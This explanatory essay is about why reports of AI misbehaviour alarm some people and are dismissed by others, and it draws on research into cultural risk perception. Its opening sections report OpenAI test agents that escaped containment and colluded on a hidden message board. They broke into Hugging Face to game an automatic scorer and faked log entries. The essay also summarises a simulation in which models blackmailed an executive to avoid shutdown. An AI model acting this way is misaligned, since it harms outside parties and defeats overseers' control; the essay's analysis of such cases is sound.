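# Why the same report of AI misbehavior alarms some people and is dismissed by others

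## How did the public read the report that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed that AI agents it was testing had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it take many steps, such as running programs, without a person approving each one. The disclosure was an AI misbehavior report, which is a published account by a company, tester or journalist of an AI system acting against what its developers or users intended.

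Some readers of such reports respond with alarm, concluding from the report that AI poses a serious danger that calls for action. Others respond with dismissal, concluding for whatever reason that it shows little or no danger from AI itself. Both responses reflect a risk perception, a person's judgment of how likely and how bad a danger is. Social scientists have spent decades studying why people who see the same evidence about climate change, vaccines or nuclear power end up with different risk perceptions, and the same question now applies to AI. The Hugging Face incident is a good place to start because many people wrote down their reactions within days, and outside researchers later checked some of the assumptions behind those reactions.

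### The incident and its investigation

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, was the first public account. It reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out an intrusion from end to end and had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. The company had found no tampering with its public models. It did not know whose AI was responsible, and it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

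Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use, and on a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had prompted the models to look for advanced attacks and, to see their full ability, had turned off safeguards that normally block such attacks. According to OpenAI, the models were "hyperfocused" on the exercises and broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions. The company called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report.

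For two weeks the public learned little more. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions on July 23, saying the company was still investigating. On August 5 OpenAI told a security conference that the agents had been using a secret message board, and on August 26 it released 37 pages of technical findings, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published with the findings, called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and for the world.

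An outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning text. Their account was much stranger than the July disclosure. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had exercises that couldn't be solved by the permitted route, and they were looking for a way to pass off cheating as honest work. In their reasoning text, agents often described the attack as outside their task, then carried on. The investigators found one agent that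 declined to take part and none that alerted a human.

### Four readings

The people who published reactions were mostly researchers, security specialists and columnists. Their writing shows how some people interpreted the report, but not how many people held each interpretation.

Some readers saw the incident as the loss of control that AI researchers had warned about for years. Scott Alexander took that view in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. He granted that OpenAI might have botched its test environment and that models had long cheated on tests, but he thought that calling the incident anything milder than a misaligned AI going rogue missed the point. A misaligned AI is one that pursues something other than what its developers intended. Gary Marcus was also alarmed, though he has spent years arguing that language models are less capable than their makers claim. In *OpenAI’s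 disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, he called for the industry to slow down or pause, and for the law to hold companies liable.

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, gave the most alarmed reading. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she listed five things she had got wrong beforehand, including the number of agents and their readiness to sacrifice their own test results to help the others. She wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover when measured against the cheating publicly known six months earlier. She thought that within another six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

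Other readers accepted that the break-in was real but blamed poor security or a badly designed test. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued that hacking into servers is what such a test asks a system to do, that no agent had gone rogue, and that the real issue was OpenAI's sloppiness. He cited Financial Times reporting that OpenAI had been warned about a "breakaway hacking incident" and that its staff were unsurprised when one happened. "Nothing fundamentally surprising or scary happened," he concluded. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Stephen Casper of Harvard told the magazine that the test seemed neither well contained nor well monitored. Willison (2026), a software developer, was more forgiving because he thought a company running dozens of such tests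 at once could more easily miss what one of them was doing.

A third group saw the report as publicity. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the July post "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second." Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, noted that both companies came out looking good, OpenAI as the maker of a frighteningly capable product and Hugging Face as the champion of open collaboration. Commercial models had refused to analyze the attack because of their safety rules, so Hugging Face's staff had used a freely downloadable Chinese model. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander complained that people described this as an open model defending the company, when the model had only read the logs after the attack had succeeded.

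The remaining complaint was about the words used to describe the incident. Startmag's *Has OpenAI really lost control of its AI?* summarized posts by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who compared OpenAI to a cook who loosens the lid of a food processor, sets it to maximum and then issues a solemn statement about the soup on the ceiling. He argued that verbs such as "escaped" shift responsibility from the people who chose the settings to the machine. In a column for her university, VUB in Brussels, the mathematician Ann Dooms similarly wrote that talk of agent "civilizations" shields serious technical blunders from scrutiny and even earns OpenAI admiration.

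Only the first of these four groups counts as alarmed under the definition above, but some people in the other three are worried too. Hutchins thinks OpenAI is "completely reckless," and Dooms expects that the worst accident is still to come. Both deny that the AI itself was the danger but think the way companies develop AI is dangerous, so their views on who should answer for the damage are close to Marcus's. Hutchins could easily count as worried in a survey about AI companies and as unworried in a survey about whether an AI had gone rogue.

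Two claims do offer reassurance about AI itself. The first is that the system only followed instructions, which would mean that better instructions are enough, and the second is that the harm was small. Alexander attributed a version of the second claim to the economist Tyler Cowen and objected that the first case is a poor guide to later ones, just as an early cancer may cause only a mild cough. His objection works for readers who already expect AI systems to become more capable and to keep behaving this way, but those who doubt either have less reason to accept the analogy.

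### What the outside investigation settled

Much of the July argument was about what OpenAI had told the models, and OpenAI's first post described the test without printing the instructions. Woodward and Floridi assumed that the models had done as they were asked. Alexander assumed that nobody had thought to forbid hacking another company. Five weeks later Wijk and colleagues reported that the instructions told each agent to use one particular weakness in its target program and warned that any other approach would fail. Agents discussed this limit at length and put enormous effort into getting around it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, was therefore closer to the truth when he told Scientific American in July that breaking into another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

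Critics of the test's design also gained evidence. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that those 198 made up 93 percent of the exercises the agents discussed on their message board. The trouble came overwhelmingly from agents that could not succeed honestly, or seemed unable to. These agents already had a trick that produced correct answers, but they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had got them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked.

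The findings on malice support the people who disliked the word "rogue." The investigators saw only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide anything from people. About 7 percent of the records contained faked entries, all of them small and obvious trials, and in the cases the investigators examined, the aim was to fool the automatic scorer. Cotra replies that the same faking would mislead a person reading the records, and that agents could have used it on human investigators if that had been their concern. This argument is about what agents might do next, so the July records cannot settle it.

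The outside team had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's security was poor, but evidence comes from OpenAI itself. The company admitted that one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand that the board existed or what it meant, and the alert that exposed the whole affair came on July 19. OpenAI's account supports Casper and Newport on this point.

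The alarmed and the security-minded both accept that containment failed, and their disagreement is narrower than their language suggests. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who has tested AI models at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have cut the test off from the outside world. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra said that relying on better containment is a "losing battle" because agents with the same motivations will be much more capable in six months. If she is right, good engineering will help only for a short time, but if she is wrong about how fast the agents will improve or how persistent their motivations are, Newport's advice to most people not to worry looks sensible.

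Some people read the report as publicity. The timing rules out the stronger version of this reading, that OpenAI invented or staged the event, because Hugging Face had announced the intrusion and reported it to the authorities before OpenAI came forward. Alexander added that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused training afterward, which would be expensive for a stunt, though Alexander conceded that this argument depends on Altman telling the full truth. The weaker version is that the event was real but OpenAI chose its words to impress. This is a claim about motive, which no search through agents' records could confirm or refute.

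The outside investigation did not satisfy everyone as a check on OpenAI either. The company set the dates, agreed the questions, could remove any non-public information, and gave feedback on emphasis and tone. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that the document was not independent, since OpenAI could also refuse the investigators access in future. The investigators had disclosed these terms themselves, took no payment, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they marked in the text. Their reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol is a more awkward limit. Six days was far too short to read the records by hand, so they used the model for much of the reading, although it had taken part in the attack and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

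### A real incident and a staged test

Before July 2026, the best-known report of AI misbehavior described a simulation. *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025 by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put sixteen models from several companies in charge of email at an invented firm. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs. The researchers had deliberately closed off milder options, and they knew of no such case in real use. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, compared with under 7 percent of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test.

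Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), criticized research of this kind by comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those earlier researchers wanted to find human-like abilities, and relied on striking anecdotes with too few control conditions. In Summerfield's view, studies of AI "scheming" were repeating the pattern: researchers wrote a contrived story, had a model continue it, and described the result in terms of beliefs and desires. The critics wanted stricter methods but did not argue that the risk was imaginary.

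Only some of these criticisms apply to the Hugging Face incident. The charge of fiction does not, since Hugging Face was a real victim with its own logs. The charge of contrivance applies in part, because the agents were in a test with safeguards off and many impossible exercises, and OpenAI does not run its public products that way. The worry about anecdotes also applies. The most quoted passages are snippets of reasoning text in which agents exclaim at finding one another, and an AI model helped to pick them out. Unlike in the blackmail study, nobody scripted the incident. OpenAI's staff did not offer the agents a message board or suggest Hugging Face as a target.

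Reports of both kinds tend to leave the same questions open, including how often the behavior occurs. For the Hugging Face attack, the same investigation gives several answers. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few percent of them. They were more than half of the 1,200 that used the message board. Among the 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off, over 90 percent joined in. A headline could honestly use any of these figures. The first is small mostly because few agents came across the board, so the last is a better guide to what an agent did once it saw others attacking.

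Reports also tend to be vague about what the model was told. The July argument depended on that missing detail, and readers assumed whatever they already thought likely.

Some of the disagreement was about vocabulary. "Scheming" usually means that a system pursues its aims while hiding them from the people overseeing it. The Hugging Face records show concealment from a scoring program but little sign of concealment from people, so the word fits loosely at best. "Rogue" is a worse choice because people who agree on every event can still disagree about whether it applies. Woodward rejected the word because he took it to mean running amok, while Hobbhahn accepted it for behavior that veered far from what OpenAI intended, without implying malicious goals.

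### Three possible explanations

People who read the same few pages from OpenAI may have reached such different conclusions because their values differ. Someone who distrusts concentrated corporate power may be inclined to blame a reckless company, while someone who cares strongly about technological progress may be inclined to see a test that went wrong and that engineers will fix. The published reactions offer only hints of this, since few of the writers described their broader views.

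Readers also reacted differently because they trust the source to different degrees. Many people distrust AI companies, and a reader who believes OpenAI sells its products by making them sound dangerous will discount the word "unprecedented" before reaching the evidence. Hutchins and Ceylan judged the announcement by how it looked and whom it benefited.

A third reason is that readers hold different beliefs about what AI is. Newport called malicious intent a "nonsensical notion" for a language model, given how such models work. A reader replied beneath his post that a capable system with a narrow goal can do great damage without malicious intent. In a survey reported in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 41.5 percent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do." Anyone who believes that has to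 read the Hugging Face report as a story about human error or human spin.

These three explanations predict different reactions. If trust matters most, doubters should take the same facts more seriously from METR than from OpenAI. If beliefs about AI matter most, learning that the agents worked around explicit instructions should change minds whoever reports it. If values matter most, neither a different source nor that detail should make much difference. We can't tell from the commentary which explanation is right, because most of it came out before the August findings and nobody questioned the same people before and after. We can't even tell how large the gap is, because measuring the difference between two groups' levels of belief or concern at one time takes a survey. The explanations may also be compatible. If people's values determine whom they trust, then distrust of OpenAI is one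 way their values affect their reaction to the report.

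## How do people's values shape what they think is dangerous?

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky tried to explain why Americans were fighting over nuclear power and pollution. They proposed what scholars call the cultural theory of risk, which holds that people notice and believe in the dangers that help justify the kind of society they want.

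The argument depends on blame, because a community that agrees a practice harms everyone can restrict it and condemn the people who engage in it. Calling a practice dangerous therefore helps people who already dislike it and threatens people whose income or standing depends on it. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan gives the example of the Book of Deuteronomy, which warns that people who defy God's commandments will suffer fever and blight. He doubts that a group with a similar social outlook in Manhattan today would blame floods and fires on blasphemy, but thinks it might well blame them on industry and excessive consumption.

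Douglas described social outlooks along two dimensions. The first, from hierarchy to egalitarianism, concerns how far rank, sex, race, age or office should decide who gets what. The second, from individualism to communitarianism, concerns how far people should fend for themselves. A person's preferences on both make up a cultural worldview. The theory predicts that individualists will resist claims of environmental danger because accepting them would lead to limits on commerce. Hierarchists will also resist them, because they see such claims as accusations against the people in charge. Egalitarian communitarians already see commerce and industry as sources of inequality and selfishness, so they readily believe that these also harm the environment.

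### Turning worldviews into scores

Wildavsky's doctoral student Karl Dake was the first to try to measure these outlooks, in the early 1990s, by surveying people in San Francisco and Oakland. He built separate scales for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism. Later researchers found that people's answers within a scale were often only weakly correlated, and that quite a few people scored high on scales that were supposed to be opposites. If someone counts as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian, the theory can't predict which dangers that person will fear.

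Kahan and his collaborators replaced these with two scales, each running between a pair of opposites. Four of their statements give the flavor:

| Statement | Agreement moves the score toward |
|---|---|
| "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." | Hierarchy |
| "Our society would be better off if the distribution of wealth was more equal." | Egalitarianism |
| "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." | Individualism |
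| "It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met." | Communitarianism |

Respondents mark how strongly they agree with each statement. The researchers reverse the numbers for egalitarian and communitarian statements, so that a high number always means more hierarchical or more individualistic, and then combine the answers on each scale. Suppose answers run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). A woman who strongly agrees that equal rights have gone too far (4) and disagrees that wealth should be more equal (2, reversed to 3) gets a hierarchy score of 3.5, the average of the two. If she agrees that government interferes too much (3) and strongly disagrees that society must meet basic needs (1, reversed to 4), her individualism score is also 3.5.

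The actual scales are longer. *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2005) used 32 statements and then split its sample at the median of each scale. Anyone above both medians, as this woman would probably be, was labeled a "hierarchical individualist." These labels only compare people with the rest of the sample, so about half of any sample will count as hierarchists, however egalitarian the sample is as a whole.

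The new scales were more internally consistent than Dake's. Researchers often measure this with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who agree with one statement on a scale reliably agree with the others. The two new scales scored 0.81 and 0.77 in the 2005 paper, while Dake's three scored between 0.60 and 0.73 when a critic tried them on Americans.

### Why someone would protect a belief

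Douglas and Wildavsky argued that people hold certain beliefs because those beliefs support their group's way of life. Many social scientists distrust this sort of explanation because a way of life has no mind and cannot make anyone believe anything. Kahan and his collaborators looked instead for psychological processes in individuals. Their general hypothesis, called cultural cognition, is that people form beliefs about danger that fit their cultural worldview. The process they emphasize most is identity-protective cognition, in which people accept or reject evidence to stay in good standing with their group.

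Kahan gives the example of a rancher who wants no outside interference with his ranch and runs it by strict rank. The people he knows honor ranching. Then someone claims that methane from cattle is warming the planet. If that is true, ranchers are harming others and the government has a reason to regulate them, so his neighbors take the claim as an attack. If he accepted it, he would be siding with the accusers. He therefore looks harder for flaws in the evidence, remembers the scientists who doubted it, and gives more credit to people who share his outlook. Kahan thinks this motive works unconsciously and that the rancher sincerely believes his conclusion.

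The same man may be quick to see danger elsewhere. Kahan expects him to worry about deviance from traditional social roles, and expects hierarchists and individualists generally to fear being left defenseless by gun control more than they fear guns. When his team asked 1,500 Americans about the vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer, hierarchists and individualists were more inclined than others to see a risk. Kahan thinks this is because hierarchists associate the vaccine with premarital sex and individualists dislike government health programs. The theory therefore predicts that nearly everyone will be alarmed by something, and that people will differ in what alarms them rather than in how timid or bold they are.

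Forming opinions this way can be sensible for an individual. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, argues that being wrong about climate change does a person no harm, since no single voter or consumer can alter the climate, while taking the wrong side among friends and relatives may lose them people whose help and affection matter every day. But when millions of people make the same choice, the public cannot agree on evidence that everyone needs. The group calls this a tragedy of the risk-perception commons, after the problem of herders who each gain by grazing one more animal and together ruin the pasture.

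This reasoning works best for beliefs that have no practical consequences for the believer. It works less well for a mother deciding whether her daughter should have the HPV vaccine, because she has something to lose by being wrong. The reasoning also explains why people would say what their friends want to hear better than it explains why they would believe it, since a climate skeptic's friend can keep quiet about the climate and stay a friend. To explain belief, Kahan also has to assume that people find it hard to keep up a pretense, or that the wish to belong affects their judgment before they notice. Both assumptions are plausible, but neither follows from comparing what people lose by being wrong with what they lose by disagreeing with their friends.

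### Nuclear power and the size of the effect

Nuclear power was one of the disputes that inspired the theory, and researchers on both sides have used it as a test. Kahan reports that in his team's national surveys, people with more egalitarian and communitarian values worried more about nuclear waste, climate change and air pollution than people with more hierarchical and individualistic values. He adds that worldviews explained these differences better than education, income, personality or political ideology did.

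Even if values predict people's sense of danger better than other factors do, they may not predict it very well. In *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* (1998), the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg complained that researchers in this field kept describing tiny correlations as strong ones. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that two things are unrelated. In a large American survey on nuclear power published in 1996, Ellen Peters and Paul Slovic reported that egalitarianism was strongly related to concern about technology. Sjöberg pointed out that the four correlations behind this statement were −0.22, −0.10, −0.01 and 0.02.

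Sjöberg preferred to ask how much of the variation in people's answers a researcher could predict from their worldview scores. In mostly European studies using Dake's approach, the figure was about 5 percent. Some defenders blamed unreliable scales, but he calculated that correcting for this would raise it to only 7 percent.

Suppose worldviews explain five percent of the variation in worry, and both follow a bell curve. About 57 of every 100 people in the more egalitarian half of the population would then be in the more worried half, compared with 43 of every 100 in the more hierarchical half. Sjöberg was right that worldview is a weak predictor of how worried a particular person is, but 57 to 43 would be a landslide in an election, and a difference of that size can still divide a country politically.

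Sjöberg also ran a test in the United States, in case Dake's scales had worked poorly in other countries. He questioned 141 members of a church organization in Fresno, California. Worldviews explained an average of 9.3 percent of the variance in how serious people thought 36 social problems were, and 3.4 percent of the variance in their ratings of 51 risks. Even the higher figure may overstate the influence of worldviews, because the scales partly measured the same opinions they were used to predict. Racial injustice was among the problems that worldviews predicted best, and Dake's egalitarianism scale already contains a statement that racial injustice is a very serious problem.

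Sjöberg's conclusion that cultural theory "simply is wrong" goes further than this evidence. The sample was small, well educated and about 60 percent liberal, and it is hard to detect the effects of different outlooks among people whose outlooks are fairly similar. Sjöberg saw no reason to think his correlations were seriously biased, but he cited a study by Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter that found a far larger effect in a more varied group. They surveyed elites ranging from military officers to leaders of the liberal media, and two ideological scales explained more than 40 percent of the variance in how risky these elites thought nuclear plants were. Sjöberg suspected that the elites differed from one another much more than ordinary people do, and that the risk questions may have been worded much like political ones. The commentators who published reactions to the Hugging Face attack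 were more like Rothman and Lichter's elites than like Fresno churchgoers, so values might divide these commentators more than they divide the public.

Sjöberg's favored alternatives also have problems. Trust in officials explained 23 percent of the variance in concern about social problems, far more than worldviews did. However, part of that measure asked how well officials were handling the same problem, and people may say officials are failing because they already think the problem is serious. For risk ratings, where he used only general trust, it explained less than 3 percent. The best predictor was how highly a person rated everything else on the list. Together with trust and general dissatisfaction, it accounted for 48 percent of the variance in risk ratings. This predictor identifies people who rate every danger as large, but it cannot explain why one person fears reactors but not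 guns while another fears guns but not reactors, which is what Douglas and Wildavsky wanted to know.

### The white male effect

Researchers found the most discussed evidence for identity-protective cognition by accident. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) reports a telephone survey in which 1,512 Americans rated 25 hazards, from nuclear power to suntanning, on a four-point scale. White men gave lower ratings than white women on all 25, while nonwhite men and women differed only on stress. Slovic told Science News' *Risky Business* that he and his colleagues "just happened to run the data by race and gender" and immediately noticed the pattern, which became known as the white male effect.

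The finding counted against the idea that women worry more for biological reasons, since a biological difference should also appear between nonwhite men and women. Flynn and his coauthors then found that only some white men accounted for the gap. Starting with the least worried, they set white men aside one at a time until the remaining white men had the same average as everyone else in the sample. They had to set aside 246 men, about 40 percent of the white men surveyed.

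Those 246 unusually unworried men were richer, better educated and more conservative than the other respondents, though fewer than half called themselves conservative. They also trusted authority more. About 63 percent trusted the experts and engineers who build, run and regulate nuclear plants, compared with 40 percent of everyone else. And 43 percent thought the country had gone too far in pushing equal rights, compared with 31 percent of the others. Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men might see less risk in the world because they control and benefit from so much of it, but said their survey could not test this.

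Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, proposed that worldviews were behind the pattern. Hierarchical white men, in their account, get much of their standing from positions in industry and government, so a claim that industry is dangerous threatens them more than anyone else. Hierarchical women traditionally get theirs from running a home and have less to defend. The test was a 2004 telephone survey of 1,844 Americans, with extra African American respondents so that the researchers could compare races. The earlier working paper gives average levels of concern on an index of nuclear power, global warming and pollution, where higher numbers mean more worry:

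| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 2.83 | 3.13 | 3.33 | 3.31 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.61 | 2.90 | 3.21 | 3.31 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 3.23 | 3.35 | 3.38 | 3.34 |

Race and sex made a large difference among hierarchical individualists but no significant difference among egalitarian communitarians. White men in the two groups were 0.62 points apart. That is about one standard deviation, the typical distance between a respondent's score and the average, and it is a large gap by the usual standards of survey research.

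Only 8 percent of the 153 Black men in the table, about a dozen people, were hierarchical individualists. The survey supports some confidence that white men with different worldviews disagree, but much less about how a hierarchical worldview affects Black men.

The same pattern appeared in later surveys on climate change. The Cultural Cognition Project (2012) reported it in a national sample of 800. In the group's 2013 data, the whole effect came from hierarchical, individualistic white men, who by its estimate made up about a sixth of the population. Among everyone else, there was no meaningful difference by race or sex.

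### Whether worldviews are just politics

McCright and Dunlap, in *Bringing Ideology In*, found much the same thing without any worldview scales. In nine Gallup surveys from 2001 to 2010, white men who called themselves conservative worried significantly less about environmental problems than other Americans did. If a standard question about politics is enough to find the effect, the worldview scales may only be a more complicated way to measure whether someone is a conservative.

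Sjöberg had raised this doubt about Dake's scales. In his Fresno sample, a scale built from support for liberal and conservative policies predicted almost exactly the same concerns as the worldview scales. He concluded that worldviews were a variation on familiar political attitudes.

In the 2005 working paper, age, sex, race, income, education, thrill-seeking, party and ideology explained 21 percent of the variance in environmental concern. Adding Kahan's two improved worldview scales raised this to 27 percent. The paper correctly describes the change as an increase of nearly 30 percent in explanatory power, but the absolute gain is six percentage points. Six points on top of party and ideology is a better result than the 5 percent in total that Sjöberg had found in earlier work, but it is still modest.

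Adding worldviews also reduced how much the political measures mattered. The researchers put all predictors on a common scale, so a coefficient farther from zero means a stronger relationship. The coefficient for ideology shrank from −0.19 to −0.06, while the one for party fell only from 0.26 to 0.18. Hierarchy had the strongest coefficient, at −0.27. The worldview measures therefore accounted for most of the relationship with ideology, but a smaller part of the relationship with party.

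Kahan would say this shows that values underlie ideology. A more mundane explanation is that 32 statements measure a person's politics more precisely than one question asking whether they are liberal or conservative. Several of the statements, about discrimination, welfare and government regulation, could appear in a political poll. In a post by the Cultural Cognition Project (2011), Kahan replied that answers to the statements are only signs of a disposition that researchers cannot observe directly, much as answers to test questions are signs of an aptitude, so nobody should mistake the statements for the cause.

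That is a fair defense of the scales as a measuring instrument, but it weakens the claim that they measure something other than politics. The evidence supports the modest version of Kahan's claim, that two worldview scores capture attitudes to risk somewhat better than a single left-right scale. It does not establish that worldviews are a separate cause that would still divide people if political parties ignored an issue.

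### Scientific knowledge and the climate gap

People often explain disputes over risk by saying that the public doesn't understand the science. Kahan's group tested this explanation in a survey of 1,540 American adults, published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2012, which measured scientific literacy and numeracy (skill with numbers). If the explanation is correct, people who score higher on both should worry more about climate change, and their values should matter less.

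The explanation failed on both counts. The most literate and numerate people were slightly less worried than the least literate and numerate, though the correlations were weaker than 0.1. More importantly, according to the Cultural Cognition Project's summary, worldviews divided opinion most among the most literate and numerate people. Greater skill went with more dismissiveness among hierarchical individualists and more concern among egalitarian communitarians.

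Kahan's group found a wider gap between people with different worldviews among those who knew more science. The group calls this "polarization," but it surveyed people only once, so it did not observe anyone's views changing. The survey also doesn't show that teaching someone science would make that person more partisan, since people with more scientific knowledge differ from others in many ways.

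Kahan thinks that able reasoners use their ability to defend their side. In explaining the study, he used the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, careful thinking. He proposed that worldviews steer both, contrary to the common assumption that slow thinking corrects the biases of fast thinking. On this view, someone good at statistics is simply better at finding fault with an unwelcome graph. He called the proposal a surmise at the time and said that experiments were under way.

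Other explanations also fit the survey. People who follow science probably also follow the news and know more about what their political side thinks. Johnson, Swedlow and Mayorga (2020) found that worldview scales predicted risk perceptions somewhat better among people with high political knowledge, as one would expect if people have to learn which opinion goes with their values. Educated respondents may also answer long questionnaires more consistently. Careless answers weaken correlations, so a group that gives fewer of them will appear more divided even if its members reason no differently. None of these explanations supports the idea that better science education would close the gap by itself, which is the most important point for anyone trying to communicate a risk.

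### Outside the United States

Kahan's team developed the scales through years of interviews with Americans, and the statements reflect American concerns. One hierarchy statement is a complaint about "criminals and welfare cheats," and others concern discrimination between Black and white people. Douglas told the team that the measures felt American. Kahan concedes that a direct translation into Swedish or Portuguese would probably work badly.

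He replies that this would not refute the theory. People everywhere may differ in how much hierarchy they want, but agreeing with a statement that reveals this in Ohio may mean something else, or nothing, in Sweden. The dangers people argue about may also differ, and he sees no reason why hierarchists in England should share American hierarchists' opinion of guns. Researchers should therefore write new statements for each country and see whether the general pattern appears there too.

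A British team has tried writing new questions. *Development and Validation of Novel Scales to Measure Cultural Worldviews* describes how the researchers cut a pool of new statements to 24 on hierarchy and 12 on individualism, then gave them to a nationally representative sample of 1,500 people. The first results matched the theory's predictions about who fears what. This is encouraging for Kahan, but a theory becomes hard to refute if researchers can respond to every failure abroad by rewriting the questions.

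The questions are not fully settled for American risks either. Johnson and colleagues tested statements from Kahan's scales alongside those from the older tradition. Statements meant to detect fatalism, the feeling that nothing one does makes a difference, ended up grouped with Kahan's communitarian ones. The statistical model fitted the answers poorly, and both sets of scales predicted people's views of risk modestly at best.

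### The problem of motive

Kahan's explanation is that people reject a danger because accepting it would lower their standing. Surveys like these can establish only that certain values and beliefs occur together, not that this motive connects them. The white male study illustrates the difficulty. In 2005, the authors explained their results by "status anxiety," in which groups compete for prestige and deny dangers that would lower their own. By 2007, they were explaining the survey by identity-protective cognition. The two ideas are related, and the working paper had said that further research would need to identify the psychological process, but the survey data could not show which explanation was better.

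These findings can also be explained without assuming that people are protecting their values or social standing. A person who grows up among skeptics hears mostly skeptical arguments, and people ordinarily learn by believing what honest people tell them. Some of the worldview statements are also beliefs about facts, such as the statement that government regulations are almost always a waste of time and money. Someone who came to that view through experience has a reason to be suspicious when a new danger turns out to require a new regulation, even if they don't care what their neighbors think.

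The difference between men and women is Kahan's best evidence against these simpler accounts. Among men, a hierarchical worldview went with much stronger skepticism about environmental dangers than it did among women, as he had predicted from their different roles. Husbands and wives in the same town presumably hear many of the same arguments, so exposure alone does not obviously explain the difference. But more of the men may have worked in industry, where they would have seen its benefits and perhaps its safety procedures firsthand. Experiments that give everyone the same information can remove differences in what people have heard, though participants still bring their earlier beliefs.

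## Does the same accident report push people further apart?

In *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*, Plous (1991) had supporters and opponents of a technology read identical descriptions of breakdowns that stopped short of disaster. Supporters noted that the safeguards had held, and opponents noted that the breakdown had happened, both correctly. Plous asked in his subtitle whether accidents make us safer. Someone who takes the supporters' view can sensibly answer yes, since the backup system worked in each near miss.

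Many reports of AI misbehavior can be read in the same two ways. In Anthropic's blackmail simulation, the executive was fictional, so nobody was harmed. One reader can conclude that the company's testing caught a problem before release, and another that the model was willing to blackmail someone.

In the Hugging Face attack, the agents got out of their test environment and into another company's systems, so a reader who wants reassurance can't say that the safeguards held. He has to point to the limited damage, or to the alert that eventually exposed the attack. With most machinery, a long run of contained faults is decent evidence that the safety system works, because the faults aren't attempts to get around it. But OpenAI's agents did look for a way around their safeguards, and if later agents are better at this, we can infer less about next year from a barrier that held last year. The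 supporters' reading is therefore weaker for AI than for a power plant, even when a test was contained.

Plous's readers picked out different facts from the same account. This does not show whether reading it pushed their views further apart, because two people can focus on opposite facts and both end up slightly more worried than before.

### What moving apart would look like

Suppose two groups of equal size read the same accident report. Beforehand, 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other are concerned about AI. The invented figures below show four possible results.

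| Outcome | More concerned group | Less concerned group | Gap | Overall concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 50% |
| Belief polarization | 65% | 35% | 30 points | 50% |
| Parallel updating | 65% | 45% | 20 points | 55% |
| Convergence | 62% | 48% | 14 points | 55% |
| Same direction, unequal amounts | 68% | 42% | 26 points | 55% |

Belief polarization means that two groups' beliefs move in opposite directions after they receive the same evidence. A poll that published only the national figure would not show this, because the two movements cancel out. In parallel updating, both groups move the same way by similar amounts, so the gap between them stays roughly the same, while in convergence the gap narrows.

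In the last row, the report makes both groups more concerned on average, but the doubters only a little. The gap between the groups therefore grows, which makes this outcome easy to confuse with polarization. Someone deciding whether to publish such a report would want to know which outcome to expect, and they can't learn that from a survey taken only afterward.

### The death penalty study

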